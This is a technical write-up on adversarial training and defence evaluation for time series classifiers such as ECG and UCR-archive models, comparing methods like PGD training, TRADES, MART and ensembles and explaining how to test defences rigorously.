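A feature detector works best on smooth signals, against a standard attack with a budget around 0.1, when the attacker doesn't know the detector exists. Food spectrographs are smooth, and so, probably, are the signals from many industrial sensors that measure slow changes, such as temperature. Under these conditions, an autoencoder may add little as a detector, but it can also give the classifier a reconstructed series, while a feature detector can only flag a series as attacked.

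Before building an autoencoder, an operator can test with little effort whether statistical features detect the attack. They can attack held-out series using the deployed classifier's gradients, compute the features and set the threshold to pass the required share of clean series. The test is worth repeating with random noise of the same size, and again with an attack budget of 0.01. If noise sets off as many alarms as the attack, the operator will need another way to tell the two apart. If detection falls to near chance at the smaller budget, they should check how often the classifier still fails there, because a missed attack matters only if it changes the label.

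## Adversarial training for time series classifiers

In adversarial training, the defender attacks the training series while the network is learning and adjusts the weights so that the network labels the attacked series correctly. This changes the classifier itself, so it needs no separate detector and there are no false alarms to handle. Training takes much longer, however, and accuracy on unattacked series often falls.

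### The min-max objective

Ordinary training looks for the weights $w$ with the lowest average loss on the training series. Adversarial training looks for the weights with the lowest average loss after an attacker has done as much damage as the budget allows. *ASAT* (2021), a paper on adversarial training for time series, gives the general form of this objective, which with an $L_\infty$ budget is

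$$\min_{w}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\ \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} L(x+\eta,\, y;\, w)\right].$$

The maximization inside the brackets is the attack, which PGD can only approximate for a deep network. Ordinary training on the perturbed series then carries out the minimization outside the brackets.

For a linear classifier with score $s$, FGSM finds this maximum exactly, so adversarial training minimises

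$$\ln\left(1 + e^{-(s - \epsilon\sum_t |w_t|)}\right).$$

In the earlier example, with a score of 0.28 and weights adding up to 2.2, an attack with a budget of 0.1 raises the loss from 0.56 to 0.66. Training can reduce this loss by raising the score or shrinking the weights. A measurement is no longer worth using if it adds less than $\epsilon$ to the score per unit of weight.

Adversarial training can lower clean accuracy because it favours measurements that an attack cannot easily reverse. Suppose two classes differ slightly at 400 time steps, where the average value is 0.05 in one class and −0.05 in the other, with independent noise of standard deviation 0.5. They also differ strongly at one step, where the averages are 1 and −1 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.75. A classifier that averages the 400 weak measurements is right 97.7% of the time on clean data, but only 2.3% of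 the time under an attack that can change each value by up to 0.1, which is enough to turn 0.05 into −0.05. A classifier that uses only the strong measurement is right 90.9% of the time on clean data and 88.5% under attack. Adversarial training favours the second classifier, which is about 7 points less accurate on clean data.

### The training loop

1. Take a batch of training series with their true labels.
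2. Hold the weights fixed and attack each series with $K$ steps of PGD, starting from a random point within the budget.
3. Compute the loss on the attacked series using the true labels. Add the loss on the clean series if the training mixes the two.
4. Hold the attacked series fixed and update the weights to reduce the loss.
5. Attack the next batch using the new weights.
6. After each pass through the training data, measure clean and robust accuracy on held-out series, using more attack steps than in training. Keep the best version of the network.

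*TSFool* (2022) describes a simpler procedure, in which the defender attacks the training set, adds the attacked copies to it and retrains the network. If the defender computes these copies only once, they don't target the retrained network's new weaknesses.

Galib and Bashyal retrained their seven networks in this way on clean and attacked EEG series. Average accuracy rose from 61% to 78% under FGSM, from 73% to 78% under BIM and from 62% to 67% under PGD. But they tested the retrained networks on attacks generated against the original networks. The results therefore show how well the old perturbations transfer, and a new attack on the retrained networks could do more damage. Even on this easy test, the plain recurrent network's accuracy under BIM fell from 73% to 66%.

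### FGSM or PGD inside the loop

FGSM takes the least compute to train against because it needs only one step per series, but the network may become robust only to one-step attacks. FGSM training lowers the loss at a single point for each series, and the network can achieve this by changing the shape of its loss surface so that the single step lands at a harmless point.

The earlier curve $L(d) = \sin(40d)$ has this shape. FGSM steps past the peak to a point where the loss is lower than at the start. Training on that point gives the network little to correct, even though smaller steps would find the peak.

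A model with this failure has high accuracy under FGSM, sometimes higher than on clean series, but near-zero accuracy under PGD at the same budget. Image networks can develop it suddenly, within one pass through the training data. The PGD test in step 6 would detect it, but an FGSM test would not.

Using several steps makes this failure less likely but doesn't rule it out. Ma and Liang (2021), in *A Regularization Method to Improve Adversarial Robustness of Neural Networks*, trained a convolutional network with ten-step PGD to sort single heartbeats into five classes. Each heartbeat has 187 measurements and a maximum amplitude of 1. They then tested the network with 100-step PGD:

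| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 0.01 | At 0.05 | At 0.1 | At 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 93.8% | 76.3% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 0.1 | 91.2% | 90.0% | 82.7% | 64.7% | 0.7% |
| 0.2 | 91.9% | 74.4% | 58.7% | 45.8% | 6.0% |
| 0.3 | 93.2% | 82.2% | 14.5% | 13.5% | 2.6% |

A network that had learned to resist perturbations of up to 0.3 should also resist those of up to 0.05, because the larger budget includes them, but this network's accuracy against the smaller perturbations was only 14.5%. Its clean accuracy was almost as high as without adversarial training, which is another sign that the training attacks were too weak. Ma and Liang give a default step size of 0.01. If they used it here, ten steps could move a measurement by only 0.1, a third of the largest budget.

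### The budget and the share of clean series

Training with a very small perturbation budget gives little protection, but a budget that is too large can ruin accuracy on clean data. Ma and Liang also used 20-step PGD to train a network on CPSC2018, a set of 12-lead ECGs with nine classes. They scaled each lead to between −1 and 1 and considered noise above 0.01 visible.

| Training budget | Clean | Attack at 0.01 | At 0.05 |
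|---|---|---|---|
| No adversarial training | 79.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| 0.005 | 83.8% | 50.2% | 1.3% |
| 0.01 | 82.7% | 63.6% | 6.9% |
| 0.05 | 73.1% | 57.3% | 39.6% |
| 0.1 | 62.9% | 50.7% | 42.9% |

Of these training budgets, 0.01 worked best against attacks at 0.01. Training at 0.1 was worse even against those attacks, because the network made so many mistakes on clean recordings. At the two smallest budgets, clean accuracy rose by three or four points. Ma and Liang attribute this to the attacked series acting as extra training data.

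The network had trouble learning when they used the full budget from the start. They therefore trained it on clean recordings for ten epochs (passes through the training data) and then raised the budget in equal steps:

$$\epsilon_t = \epsilon\,\frac{t - 10}{t_{\max} - 10}.$$

With 70 epochs and a final budget of 0.01, the budget is 0.005 at epoch 40.

The loss can also include clean series. If a share $c$ of the weight goes to the attacked series $x'$, the loss is

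$$c\,L(x', y; w) + (1-c)\,L(x, y; w).$$

Mądry and colleagues trained only on attacked images ($c = 1$). Ma and Liang used $c = 0.5$. Shao and colleagues also used $c = 0.5$, including the clean series to preserve accuracy on natural ECGs.

Mixing clean and attacked series in a batch can cause problems in networks with batch normalisation, which rescales features using their average and spread in the current batch. The two kinds of series have different feature distributions, so the combined statistics may suit neither. Ismail Fawaz describes a remedy from image research that uses separate normalisation layers for clean and attacked inputs. It improved accuracy on clean images, although earlier work had considered a trade-off between accuracy and robustness inevitable.

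A defender can adversarially train a network from scratch or fine-tune one already trained on clean data. For the CERN beam-loss classifier, *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment* reports that fine-tuning gave better clean and robust accuracy than adversarial training from scratch, but it gives no figures for training from scratch. Fine-tuning also takes less compute, because only the last part of training includes attacks.

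### TRADES and MART

TRADES, a method that image researchers introduced in 2019, separates accuracy on clean inputs from stability under attack. It minimises

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[L(x, y; w) + \beta \max_{\|\eta\|_\infty \leq \epsilon} \text{KL}\big(f(x)\,\|\,f(x+\eta)\big)\right],$$

where $f$ gives the class probabilities. The first term rewards correct labels on clean series. The second penalises any change in the probabilities under attack, whether or not the clean prediction was right. A larger $\beta$ puts more weight on stability, usually at some cost in clean accuracy.

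Suppose a two-class network gives the true class a probability of 0.9 on the clean series and 0.6 on the attacked one. The clean loss is 0.105 and the divergence is 0.226, so the total loss is 0.33 with $\beta = 1$ and 1.46 with $\beta = 6$. Training only on the attacked series would give a loss of 0.51.

The attack inside TRADES must start from a nonzero perturbation. At $\eta = 0$, the outputs for the original and perturbed series are identical, so the divergence between them is at its minimum and its gradient is zero.

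Misclassification-aware adversarial training (MART) adds a similar divergence term to a loss on the attacked series, but weights it by one minus the probability that the network assigns to the true class on the clean series. A series with a probability of 0.9 gets a weight of 0.1, and one with 0.3 gets 0.7. The divergence term therefore counts more for series that the network misclassifies or classifies correctly with low confidence.

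Chen, Si and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of ECG Classification Based on Lipschitz Constraints*, compared the three methods on a network whose final layers limit how fast the output can change. They scored each method by the geometric mean of its clean accuracy and its average accuracy over a range of PGD budgets.

| Data | Adversarial training | TRADES | MART |
|---|---|---|---|
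| Single heartbeats | 91.0% | 88.0% | 91.0% |
| 12-lead ECGs | 52.3% | 74.6% | 83.0% |

The PGD attack probably didn't work properly on the MART network, so the 12-lead results are less decisive than they look. At a budget of 0.01, the network's accuracy was 84.9% both before and after 100 steps of PGD. With the same budget and number of steps, the momentum method (MIM) cut accuracy to 61.3%. Even with ten times the budget, PGD only cut it to 74.7%. A stronger attack could change the scores and perhaps the ranking.

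According to Galib and Bashyal, an earlier study by Siddiqui and colleagues in 2020 compared adversarial training, TRADES and feature denoising, which adds layers that filter noise from the network's internal features. Siddiqui and colleagues attacked the defended models with FGSM, PGD and three black-box methods, but used only one type of classifier. Galib and Bashyal tested seven to see how much the architecture mattered.

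### What the extra steps cost

Each PGD step needs a forward pass to compute the loss and a backward pass to compute its gradient. Updating the weights needs another pair. If ordinary training takes one pair per batch, training only on series attacked with $K$ PGD steps takes about $K + 1$ pairs, and adding the clean series brings this to about $K + 2$.

The table compares this estimate with the training times that Ma and Liang and Han measured. All the networks trained on both clean and attacked series. For the 12-lead ECGs, the estimate accounts for the ten epochs without attacks.

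| Network and data | PGD steps | Estimated increase | Measured increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, heartbeats | 10 | 12-fold | 3.6-fold |
| Convolutional, heartbeats | 10 | 12-fold | 7.2-fold |
| Convolutional, 12-lead ECGs | 20 | 19-fold | 6-fold |
| InceptionTime, UCR archive | 40 | 42-fold | 22-fold |
| ResNet18, UCR subset | 40 | 42-fold | 38-fold |

The measured increases are smaller, probably because data loading time doesn't grow with the number of steps and an attack step doesn't need the gradients for the weights. Still, training time quickly becomes prohibitive. Ma and Liang estimated that 100-step PGD would take 60 hours for each 12-lead network, or 660 hours to try 11 budgets.

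Fine-tuning can avoid most of this computation. If a network trains for 90 epochs on clean series and then for 10 on series attacked with ten steps, the computation equals that of $90 + 10 \times 11 = 200$ clean epochs. Adversarial training for all 100 epochs would take the equivalent of 1,100.

Another way to save time is to update the weights after every attack step, since one backward pass can compute the gradients for both the series and the weights. Shafahi and colleagues published this method in 2019. Shao and colleagues describe it but decided against it because they wanted to train on smooth perturbations, and the intermediate ones were too rough.

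### PGD training against an ensemble on the UCR archive

Han tested adversarial training with InceptionTime on the 128 datasets of the UCR archive, training the network on both clean series and series attacked with 40 steps of PGD. Average clean accuracy fell from 82.3% to 80.7%, and accuracy under PGD rose from 43.7% to 53.8%. PGD had lowered the original network's accuracy by 38.6 points, so adversarial training recovered about a quarter of the loss. If Han's training times are in seconds, adversarial training took 20 days, compared with 22 hours for the original network.

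Han doesn't give the step size of the training attack. If it was 0.0005, as in the test attacks, 40 steps could move a measurement by at most 0.02, a fifth of the 0.1 limit. That could explain the modest gain.

Han's alternative is to average the outputs of six networks. One trains on unaltered series, and each of the others has a layer that alters the series before classification:

- The first adds uniform noise of up to 1 in either direction to about three quarters of the measurements.
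- The second sets about half of the measurements to zero.
- The third sets short segments to zero, up to a quarter of the series in total.
- The fourth adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.3.
- The fifth smooths the series with a weighted moving average.

These layers stay active when the network classifies new series. Han also tested defensive distillation, which trains a second network to reproduce the first network's class probabilities.

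| InceptionTime | No defence | Adversarial training | Ensemble | Distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 82.3% | 80.7% | 83.9% | 80.8% |
| FGSM | 48.6% | 57.9% | 62.9% | 48.0% |
| BIM | 45.3% | 57.7% | 54.3% | 48.3% |
| PGD | 43.7% | 53.8% | 55.9% | 45.7% |
| Smooth attack | 47.8% | 55.6% | 56.1% | 57.9% |
| SWAP | 46.3% | 50.9% | 58.1% | 58.0% |
| C&W | 44.6% | 52.0% | 57.2% | 57.1% |
| Training time | 1 | 22 | 6.5 | 3.1 |

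The smooth attack is from Pialla and colleagues, SWAP pushes the second-ranked class just above the first, and C&W searches for a small perturbation that flips the label. The ensemble did better than adversarial training under five of the six attacks and took 29% as long to train. On ResNet18, with a subset of the datasets, it did better under all six, and accuracy under PGD was 49.5% without a defence, 64.3% with adversarial training and 66.8% with the ensemble.

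The 2.1-point lead under PGD on InceptionTime is too small to show which defence is better. Han's PGD is nearly identical to BIM, so the two attacks should give almost the same accuracy. But the adversarially trained network's accuracy differs by 3.9 points between them, and it beats the ensemble under BIM.

The attacks also do not appear to have accounted for the ensemble's randomness. Four of the six networks alter the series differently each time, so a gradient computed for one random alteration may be inaccurate for the next. Han's theoretical argument relies on this mismatch. An attacker can reduce it by averaging the gradient over many random alterations before taking the sign. Han averaged clean accuracy over five runs but does not report averaging gradients. The 1,000 steps of BIM and PGD average out some of the randomness, because each step uses new alterations, but FGSM takes only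 one step. The ensemble's robust accuracy could therefore be lower against a defence-aware attack.

Some of the improvement may come from averaging several networks, which often improves accuracy by itself, rather than from the alterations. Han didn't test an ensemble of six ordinary networks. Each altered network was less accurate than the original on clean series, with accuracies between 75.2% and 81.3%.

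### Alternatives for heart signals

Ma and Liang proposed a way to make a network robust without attacking it during training. If the network is roughly linear near a series, a perturbation of up to $\epsilon$ can change the true class's score $z_y$ by at most $\epsilon\|w_y\|_1$, where $w_y$ is the gradient of that score with respect to the series. Their noise-to-signal ratio compares this change with the score itself:

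$$R = \frac{\epsilon\,\|w_y\|_1}{|z_y|}.$$

The training loss includes a penalty $\beta\ln(R+1)$, with $\epsilon$ set to 1. In the linear example, $R = 2.2/0.28 = 7.9$, which is the reciprocal of the break-even budget, 0.127. Lowering $R$ therefore raises the budget an attacker needs. The penalty requires the gradient of a gradient, so training on heartbeats took 8.9 hours, about as long as ten-step adversarial training.

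In Ma and Liang's tests, this method was more accurate than adversarial training, with 72.4% compared with 64.7% on heartbeats attacked with a budget of 0.1, and 67.3% compared with 63.6% on 12-lead ECGs attacked with a budget of 0.01. But its accuracy varied erratically with $\beta$. On the heartbeat validation data, accuracy at a budget of 0.1 was 73.7% with $\beta = 0.3$, 53.0% with 0.4 and 71.8% with 0.7. These jumps suggest that chance plays a large part in each training run, and Ma and Liang chose the best of nine runs.

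Shao and colleagues found the opposite ranking on the single-lead ECGs of the atrial fibrillation challenge. Their own method, adversarial distillation, trains a network on clean and attacked ECGs, then trains a second network on both kinds of ECG to reproduce the first one's probabilities. They tested each defence with PGD attacks on the undefended network and with PGD attacks on the defended network itself:

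| Defence | Attack computed on undefended network | Attack computed on defended network |
|---|---|---|
| None | 39.1% | 39.1% |
| Penalty on large gradients | 75.2% | 38.1% |
| Defensive distillation | 75.6% | 45.8% |
| Noise-to-signal penalty | 83.2% | 71.0% |
| Adversarial training | 85.4% | 78.6% |
| Adversarial distillation | 86.1% | 81.2% |

The second column shows that the gradient penalty gave no protection against an attack on the defended network and defensive distillation gave little, although all five defences would look useful from the first column alone.

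The noise-to-signal penalty may have done worse here because Shao and colleagues set $\beta$ to 1, whereas Ma and Liang chose a separate value for each network and dataset. Adversarial distillation beat adversarial training by an average of 2.6 points over five training runs, but it requires training two networks. Shao and colleagues also duplicated recordings from the rarer classes before splitting the data, so copies of the same recording could be in both the training and test sets, which would inflate all the accuracies.

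A third approach is meant to keep the networks in an ensemble from sharing weaknesses. Wiedeman and Wang (2024), in *Decorrelative network architecture for robust electrocardiogram classification*, penalized correlations between the networks' internal features, which added about ten minutes to roughly six hours of training per network. Their PGD attack targeted all the networks in an ensemble together.

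| Ensemble | Single-lead, clean | PGD at 50 | 12-lead, clean | PGD at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 83.8% | 2.8% | 80.3% | 13.5% |
| Decorrelated | 84.4% | 15.1% | 79.7% | 13.3% |
| Adversarially trained | 83.4% | 53.3% | 58.4% | 21.8% |
| Both methods | 80.1% | 58.6% | 58.1% | 34.0% |

Adversarial training is better than decorrelation alone for getting labels right, but decorrelation is more useful for recognising doubtful predictions. Wiedeman and Wang combined decorrelation with a scheme that gives different networks different frequency bands, and measured how often a prediction was either right and confident or wrong and uncertain. Under PGD at 50, the combination averaged 67.7% across confidence thresholds, compared with 57.2% for adversarial training. The ensemble's labels were right only 5.6% of the time, so this helps only if someone reviews the uncertain cases.

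Adversarial training lowered the clean accuracy of Wiedeman and Wang's ensemble by 22 points on the 12-lead data, but Ma and Liang gained three points on the same dataset with a perturbation budget of 0.01. Wiedeman and Wang tested budgets from 0.025 to 0.175. If they trained with similar budgets, the drop in accuracy is consistent with Ma and Liang's results, in which clean accuracy fell to 62.9% at a training budget of 0.1.

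### Attacks missing from training

An adversarially trained network may fail once an attack exceeds the perturbation limit used in training. In Ma and Liang's heartbeat tests, the network trained with a limit of 0.1 had an accuracy of 64.7% against attacks with the same limit and 0.7% against attacks with a limit of 0.2.

A different attack can also succeed, even if it stays within the limit on perturbation size used in training. Ma and Liang tested their networks with the smooth ECG attack of Han and colleagues, which blurs the perturbation before adding it. Blurring can't increase the largest change, so PGD could in principle find every smooth perturbation too.

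| Network | Budget | PGD | Smooth attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12-lead ECGs, no adversarial training | 0.01 | 0.4% | 55.3% |
| 12-lead ECGs, trained at 0.05 | 0.01 | 57.3% | 34.2% |
| Heartbeats, fully connected, no adversarial training | 0.05 | 1.9% | 20.4% |
| Heartbeats, fully connected, trained at 0.1 | 0.05 | 73.4% | 49.3% |

The smooth attack was much weaker than PGD on the original networks but stronger on the adversarially trained ones. Training had made these networks resistant to the perturbations that PGD finds, but other perturbations within the same budget still worked. The robust accuracy of the 12-lead network at 0.01 is therefore at most 34.2%, not 57.3%. An exception was the convolutional heartbeat network trained at 0.1, which was more accurate under the smooth attack than under PGD.

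Ma and Liang report that some of the adversarially trained 12-lead networks did worse under random noise than under PGD, another sign that PGD was missing harmful changes. They suggest that adversarial training protects mainly against the type of attack used in training.

Adversarial training on smooth perturbations can also protect against PGD. After Shao and colleagues trained a network on smooth attacks, its accuracy was 80.4% under a smooth attack and 78.6% under PGD. Such results apply only to the attacks tested. *Boosting Certified Robustness for Time Series Classification with Efficient Self-Ensemble* (2024) points out that adversarial training offers no theoretical guarantee.

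### Training under dynamic time warping limits

The attacks used in adversarial training don't have to use an $L_\infty$ budget. *Training Robust Deep Models for Time-Series Domain* (2022) argues that such budgets are poorly suited to time series because the data contain sharp peaks and fast oscillations.

Belkhouja and colleagues use a min-max objective with a distance based on the global alignment kernel. This kernel combines all possible alignments of two series, whereas dynamic time warping (DTW) uses only the one with the smallest total distance. The kernel is smooth enough for gradient methods, but computing it in full at every training step would be slow, so their algorithm keeps a moving average of estimates from successive steps. It updates the perturbations and the network's weights in turn. They also analyse how quickly the algorithm converges. The same framework works with DTW.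 In their experiments, their method produced more robust networks than earlier forms of adversarial training.

The choice of distance matters even more in training than in testing. If an attack changes a series' true class during a test, the evaluator may count a correct prediction as an error. If this happens in training, the network learns the wrong label. For example, if a DTW limit lets the attack make a regular heart rhythm irregular and the network trains on the result with the label "normal", it learns to ignore one of the main signs of atrial fibrillation. Before training with DTW limits, the defender should ask someone who can read the data to check that the attacked series still belong to their original classes.

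### Small training sets

Many UCR datasets have too few series for adversarial training to be reliable. On the Coffee dataset, for example, a network can learn to resist attacks on all 28 training series but not on unseen series. Perturbing the same series in new ways adds little information about how other coffee samples differ. Ma and Liang cite their own earlier work suggesting that larger training sets can make networks more robust.

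A small validation set also makes the budget hard to choose. Ma and Liang had 45 validation recordings for the 12-lead network, five per class, so each recording changed accuracy by 2.2 points. Their combined score was 79.6% for a training budget of 0.01 and 78.0% for 0.02, a gap that one or two recordings could close. With a small dataset, it is safer to set the budget from the noise or tampering expected in practice, as the CERN study did, and to repeat the training with several random seeds and data splits.

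## Testing whether a defence works

A defence can look strong because the attack used to test it was weak. For example, the gradient penalty that Shao and colleagues tested helped only against attacks computed on the undefended network. In *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019) list the mistakes that most often lead researchers to overrate a defence. They warn against following their checklist mechanically, because a useless defence could pass every item and some of the strongest defences known at the time did not pass them all.

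### A test procedure

1. Fix the threat model: the attacker's goal, what they know about the system, and where and by how much they can change a series.
2. Record clean accuracy and, if the defence includes a detector, the clean pass rate.
3. Add random noise of the same size as the attack and record accuracy again.
4. Attack the classifier with FGSM.
5. Attack it with PGD. Double the number of steps and add random restarts until accuracy stops falling.
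6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 over a range of budgets, up to one so large that accuracy should reach zero.
7. Repeat steps 4 to 6 with an attacker who knows the whole defended system, including the preprocessing and any detector or reformer.

The threat model should assume that the attacker knows how the defence works. A defender may keep some information secret, but Carlini and colleagues ask that a secret be easy to replace after a leak and impossible to extract by querying the system. Random numbers generated anew for each series meet both conditions. An autoencoder's weights are a poor secret because replacing them requires training a new network.

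The noise in step 3 is a control, but it can also serve as a crude attack if the evaluator tries at least 10,000 draws per series and counts the series as broken when any draw changes its label. It can't replace gradient attacks because it can easily miss rare errors. If one random change in a billion causes an error, a million draws have only a 0.1% chance of finding one.

Suppose accuracy in step 5 is 61% after 50 PGD steps, 55% after 100 and still 55% after 200. The attack has probably converged, and stopping at 50 steps would have overstated robustness by six percentage points. Carlini and colleagues recommend at least ten random starting points. They report that attacks on photographs usually converge within 100 to 1,000 steps, although one case took a million. Few realistic attackers could run 100 steps but not 1,000.

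BIM adds little to a test that already includes PGD. An attack that doesn't use gradients is more informative, and so is one that creates altered series using an undefended copy of the network and then tries them on the defended one. For an adversarially trained classifier, at least one attack should differ from the one used in training.

A series counts as robust only if the classifier labels it correctly under every attack. Suppose that, out of 100 series, one attack causes errors on series 1 to 30 and another on series 21 to 50. Accuracy is 70% under each attack, but the classifier labels only 50 series correctly under both, so robust accuracy is at most 50%.

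The budget sweep can reveal impossible results. If two series from different classes differ by at most 0.6 at any time step, the series halfway between them is within 0.3 of both. A classifier can give that halfway series only one label, so at a budget of 0.3 it can't be robust on both. At 0.6, the attacker can turn one into the other. An evaluator can measure the distance from each test series to the nearest one of another class, and check that accuracy has collapsed by the time the budget reaches those distances.

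It also helps to run the same attack code on the undefended classifier. If the attack fails there too, the problem is probably in the code.

### Signs that a defence only hides gradients

Gradient attacks fail when the gradient is zero, wrong or random, even if a change of the allowed size would fool the classifier. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences from a 2018 machine learning conference and found that seven relied on this effect. They defeated six of these completely and the seventh partially, within the limits each defence's inventors had set for the attacker.

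The linear classifier with weights $(0.8, -0.5, 0.3, -0.6)$, which gave its series a score of 0.28, shows how easily this can happen. Multiplying every weight by 100 raises the score to 28, but every series keeps its label and an attack still needs a budget of only about 0.127. The input gradient contains the factor $1-p$, which is now about $7 \times 10^{-13}$. In 32-bit arithmetic, $p$ rounds to exactly 1 and the computed gradient is zero, so FGSM and BIM leave the series unchanged and the classifier appears perfectly robust. Random noise would expose the error, because at a budget of 0.15 one in 16 patterns of random signs flips the label. PGD might also succeed if its random start lowers the score enough to make the computed gradient nonzero.

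Athalye and colleagues list five warning signs. Most of them can also result from a badly configured attack, so the evaluator should rule that out first.

| Warning sign | Why it shouldn't happen | Mistake to rule out |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM does more damage than PGD | PGD can search everywhere that FGSM can reach | PGD's steps are too small or too few |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box one | A white-box attacker has all the same information and more | The white-box attack leaves out part of the system |
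| Random noise finds errors that PGD misses | Both search within the same budget | PGD has too few restarts |
| A larger budget does no more damage | The larger budget includes every smaller change | The step size or number of steps stayed the same |
| Accuracy stays high at a very large budget | The attacker could substitute a series from another class | The code clips series to a narrow range |

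The fourth sign applies to iterative attacks. FGSM can become less effective at large budgets even against an undefended network, as it did on FordA in the 2019 benchmark.

Kroll's results for the TS-TCC encoder show the first two signs, with BIM in place of PGD in the first.

A defence can show none of the five warning signs and still owe most of its apparent robustness to hidden gradients, as *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (2022) reports for a randomised defence called Parametric Noise Injection. *Indicators of Attack Failure* (2021) instead proposes six measurements of the attack's own progress, which automatically detect when its search has gone wrong. They can help an evaluator find the fault, whereas a low success rate alone could mean either a strong defence or a broken attack.

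### Randomised and non-differentiable defences

A defence that rounds every measurement to the nearest 0.1 has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, because a tiny change rarely alters the rounded value. Rounding doesn't remove larger changes, though. In the linear example, a budget of 0.2 turns the series into $(0.7, 0.6, -0.4, 0.5)$, which rounding doesn't change, and the score falls to −0.16. A detector's yes-or-no decision also has a gradient of zero except at the threshold, where the output jumps. To compute gradients, the evaluator needs a smooth approximation of these steps, but should always check the resulting series on the real system.

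An attack on a randomised defence, such as Han's ensemble, has to average the gradient over many random draws. Carlini and colleagues suggest fixing the random numbers first. If the attack still fails, it is probably faulty. If it works, the evaluator can gradually restore the randomness and see how much protection that adds. Attacks without gradients are a poor check here, because in 2019 randomised models were the most common kind on which they failed.

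The number of attempts also matters when a defence is randomised. If a defended classifier mislabels an attacked series 30% of the time, an attacker who can submit it five times has an 83% chance of at least one wrong label. The threat model should therefore state how many attempts the attacker gets.

### One measure for a classifier with a detector

Robust accuracy and detection rate don't show separately how often an attack on the whole system succeeds. An attack succeeds when the detector accepts a series and the classifier mislabels it, so the quantity to report is

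$$U = \frac{\text{attacked series that the system accepts and mislabels}}{\text{all attacked series}}.$$

This is the undetected error rate. It should be reported with the clean pass rate, because a detector that rejected every input would have an undetected error rate of zero.

Suppose the classifier's robust accuracy is 0.44 and the detector catches 0.90 of attacked series. If detection and misclassification are independent, then

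$$U = (1 - 0.44) \times (1 - 0.90) = 0.056.$$

Out of 1,000 attacked series, the classifier mislabels 560 and the detector misses 100. If these errors are independent, 56 series are in both groups. But the same two rates allow any overlap from 0 to 100, so $U$ could be anything from 0 to 0.10.

Independence is doubtful because the same perturbation affects both outcomes. A detector that compares labels before and after reconstruction tends to catch the series whose labels changed, which lowers $U$. But if a series is close to the boundary between classes, a small change may fool the classifier without triggering the detector, which raises $U$. The evaluator should therefore count the series that both fool the classifier and evade the detector, instead of multiplying the two rates. An attacker who knows about the detector will look for such series, so the detection rate of 0.90 may no longer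 hold. $U$ could then rise to 0.56, or higher if the first attack wasn't the strongest possible.

*Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (Tramèr, 2021) uses a stricter measure that also counts a failure if the system rejects or mislabels the clean series. When a paper reports only a separate rate for each kind of failure, the sum of those rates is an upper bound on this measure. For example, if a system rejects 5% of clean series, misses 10% of attacks and has an 8% error rate on clean series, it fails on at most 23% of series under the attacks tested.

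Tramèr also proves that a detector robust at budget $\epsilon$ can be turned into a classifier equally robust at $\epsilon/2$. If the detector accepts an attacked series, the classifier keeps its label. If the detector rejects it, the classifier searches within $\epsilon/2$ of the attacked series for one that the detector accepts, and uses that label. Such a series always exists, because the original is within $\epsilon/2$. Any series the search finds is within $\epsilon$ of the original, so the detector's robustness guarantees that its label is correct. The search would take far too long in practice, but the result helps in judging whether a detector's claimed robustness is plausible.

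Tramèr checked 14 image detectors and found that the reported results for 12 of them implied that classifiers could be far more robust than any known at the time. One detector had a reported robust accuracy with detection of 75% at an $L_2$ budget of 2.9, while the best classifier reached 30% at half that budget. Most of the 14 had been tested only against attacks that were not designed to evade the detector.

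The same check works for time series under an $L_\infty$ budget. On single heartbeats, the convolutional network that Ma and Liang trained at a budget of 0.1 was 82.7% accurate against attacks with a budget of 0.05. A detector with a claimed robust accuracy of 95% at 0.1 on the same data would imply a much more accurate classifier at 0.05. The proof needs a distance that obeys the triangle inequality, so it doesn't cover DTW.

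### Attackers who know about the defence

Carlini and Wagner (2017) reported in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust* that MagNet failed against a stronger attacker. In *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, Razmi, Lou and colleagues found that RADAR caught all the conventional adversarial examples they tried but far fewer of a later kind, which distorts a model's explanation instead of its label. *Towards an Awareness of Time Series Anomaly Detection Models' Adversarial Vulnerability* (Tariq, Le and Woo, 2022) reports that time series anomaly detectors are themselves vulnerable to FGSM and PGD.

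A high detection rate under a defence-unaware attack therefore shows only that the detector recognises the traces of one attack whose designer had no reason to hide them. Carlini and colleagues consider such a test a bare minimum. A defence that fails it won't stop an informed attacker either, but passing it is little evidence that the defence would stop one. Most published detection rates for time series come from tests of this kind.

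In a defence-aware test, the attack must aim to produce series that the system both accepts and mislabels, because these are what the undetected error rate counts. If the attack succeeds less often than one designed without knowledge of the defence, the evaluator needs to improve the defence-aware attack, since an informed attacker can always ignore what they know.

### Small test sets, averages and thresholds

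Many UCR test sets are too small to measure robust accuracy precisely. The table shows the range of true accuracies compatible with a measured accuracy of 50%, at 95% confidence.

| Dataset | Test series | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Coffee | 28 | 33% to 67% |
| SyntheticControl | 300 | 44% to 56% |
| CBF | 900 | 47% to 53% |
| ChlorineConcentration | 3,840 | 48% to 52% |

A defence that withstood an attack on all 28 series in Coffee could still fail on about 10% of coffee samples in general.

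Comparing two defences on the same test series is more precise than comparing two separate percentages, but the result can still be uncertain when the test set is small. If defence A is right on five series that B gets wrong, and B is right on two that A gets wrong, A leads by three series, which is 11 percentage points on Coffee. If the two defences were equally good, a split at least as uneven as five to two would still occur 45% of the time. These calculations also leave out the variation between training runs, which can only be measured by repeating the training.

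Averages over many datasets can hide failures. If a defence raises robust accuracy from 40% to 90% on half the datasets and lowers it from 40% to 10% on the other half, the average gain is 10 points, but someone whose data resemble the second half would be better off without the defence. An unweighted average also gives Coffee's 28 test series as much influence as ChlorineConcentration's 3,840. Results for each dataset, or at least the number of datasets on which the defence lowered robust accuracy, are more useful than an average alone.

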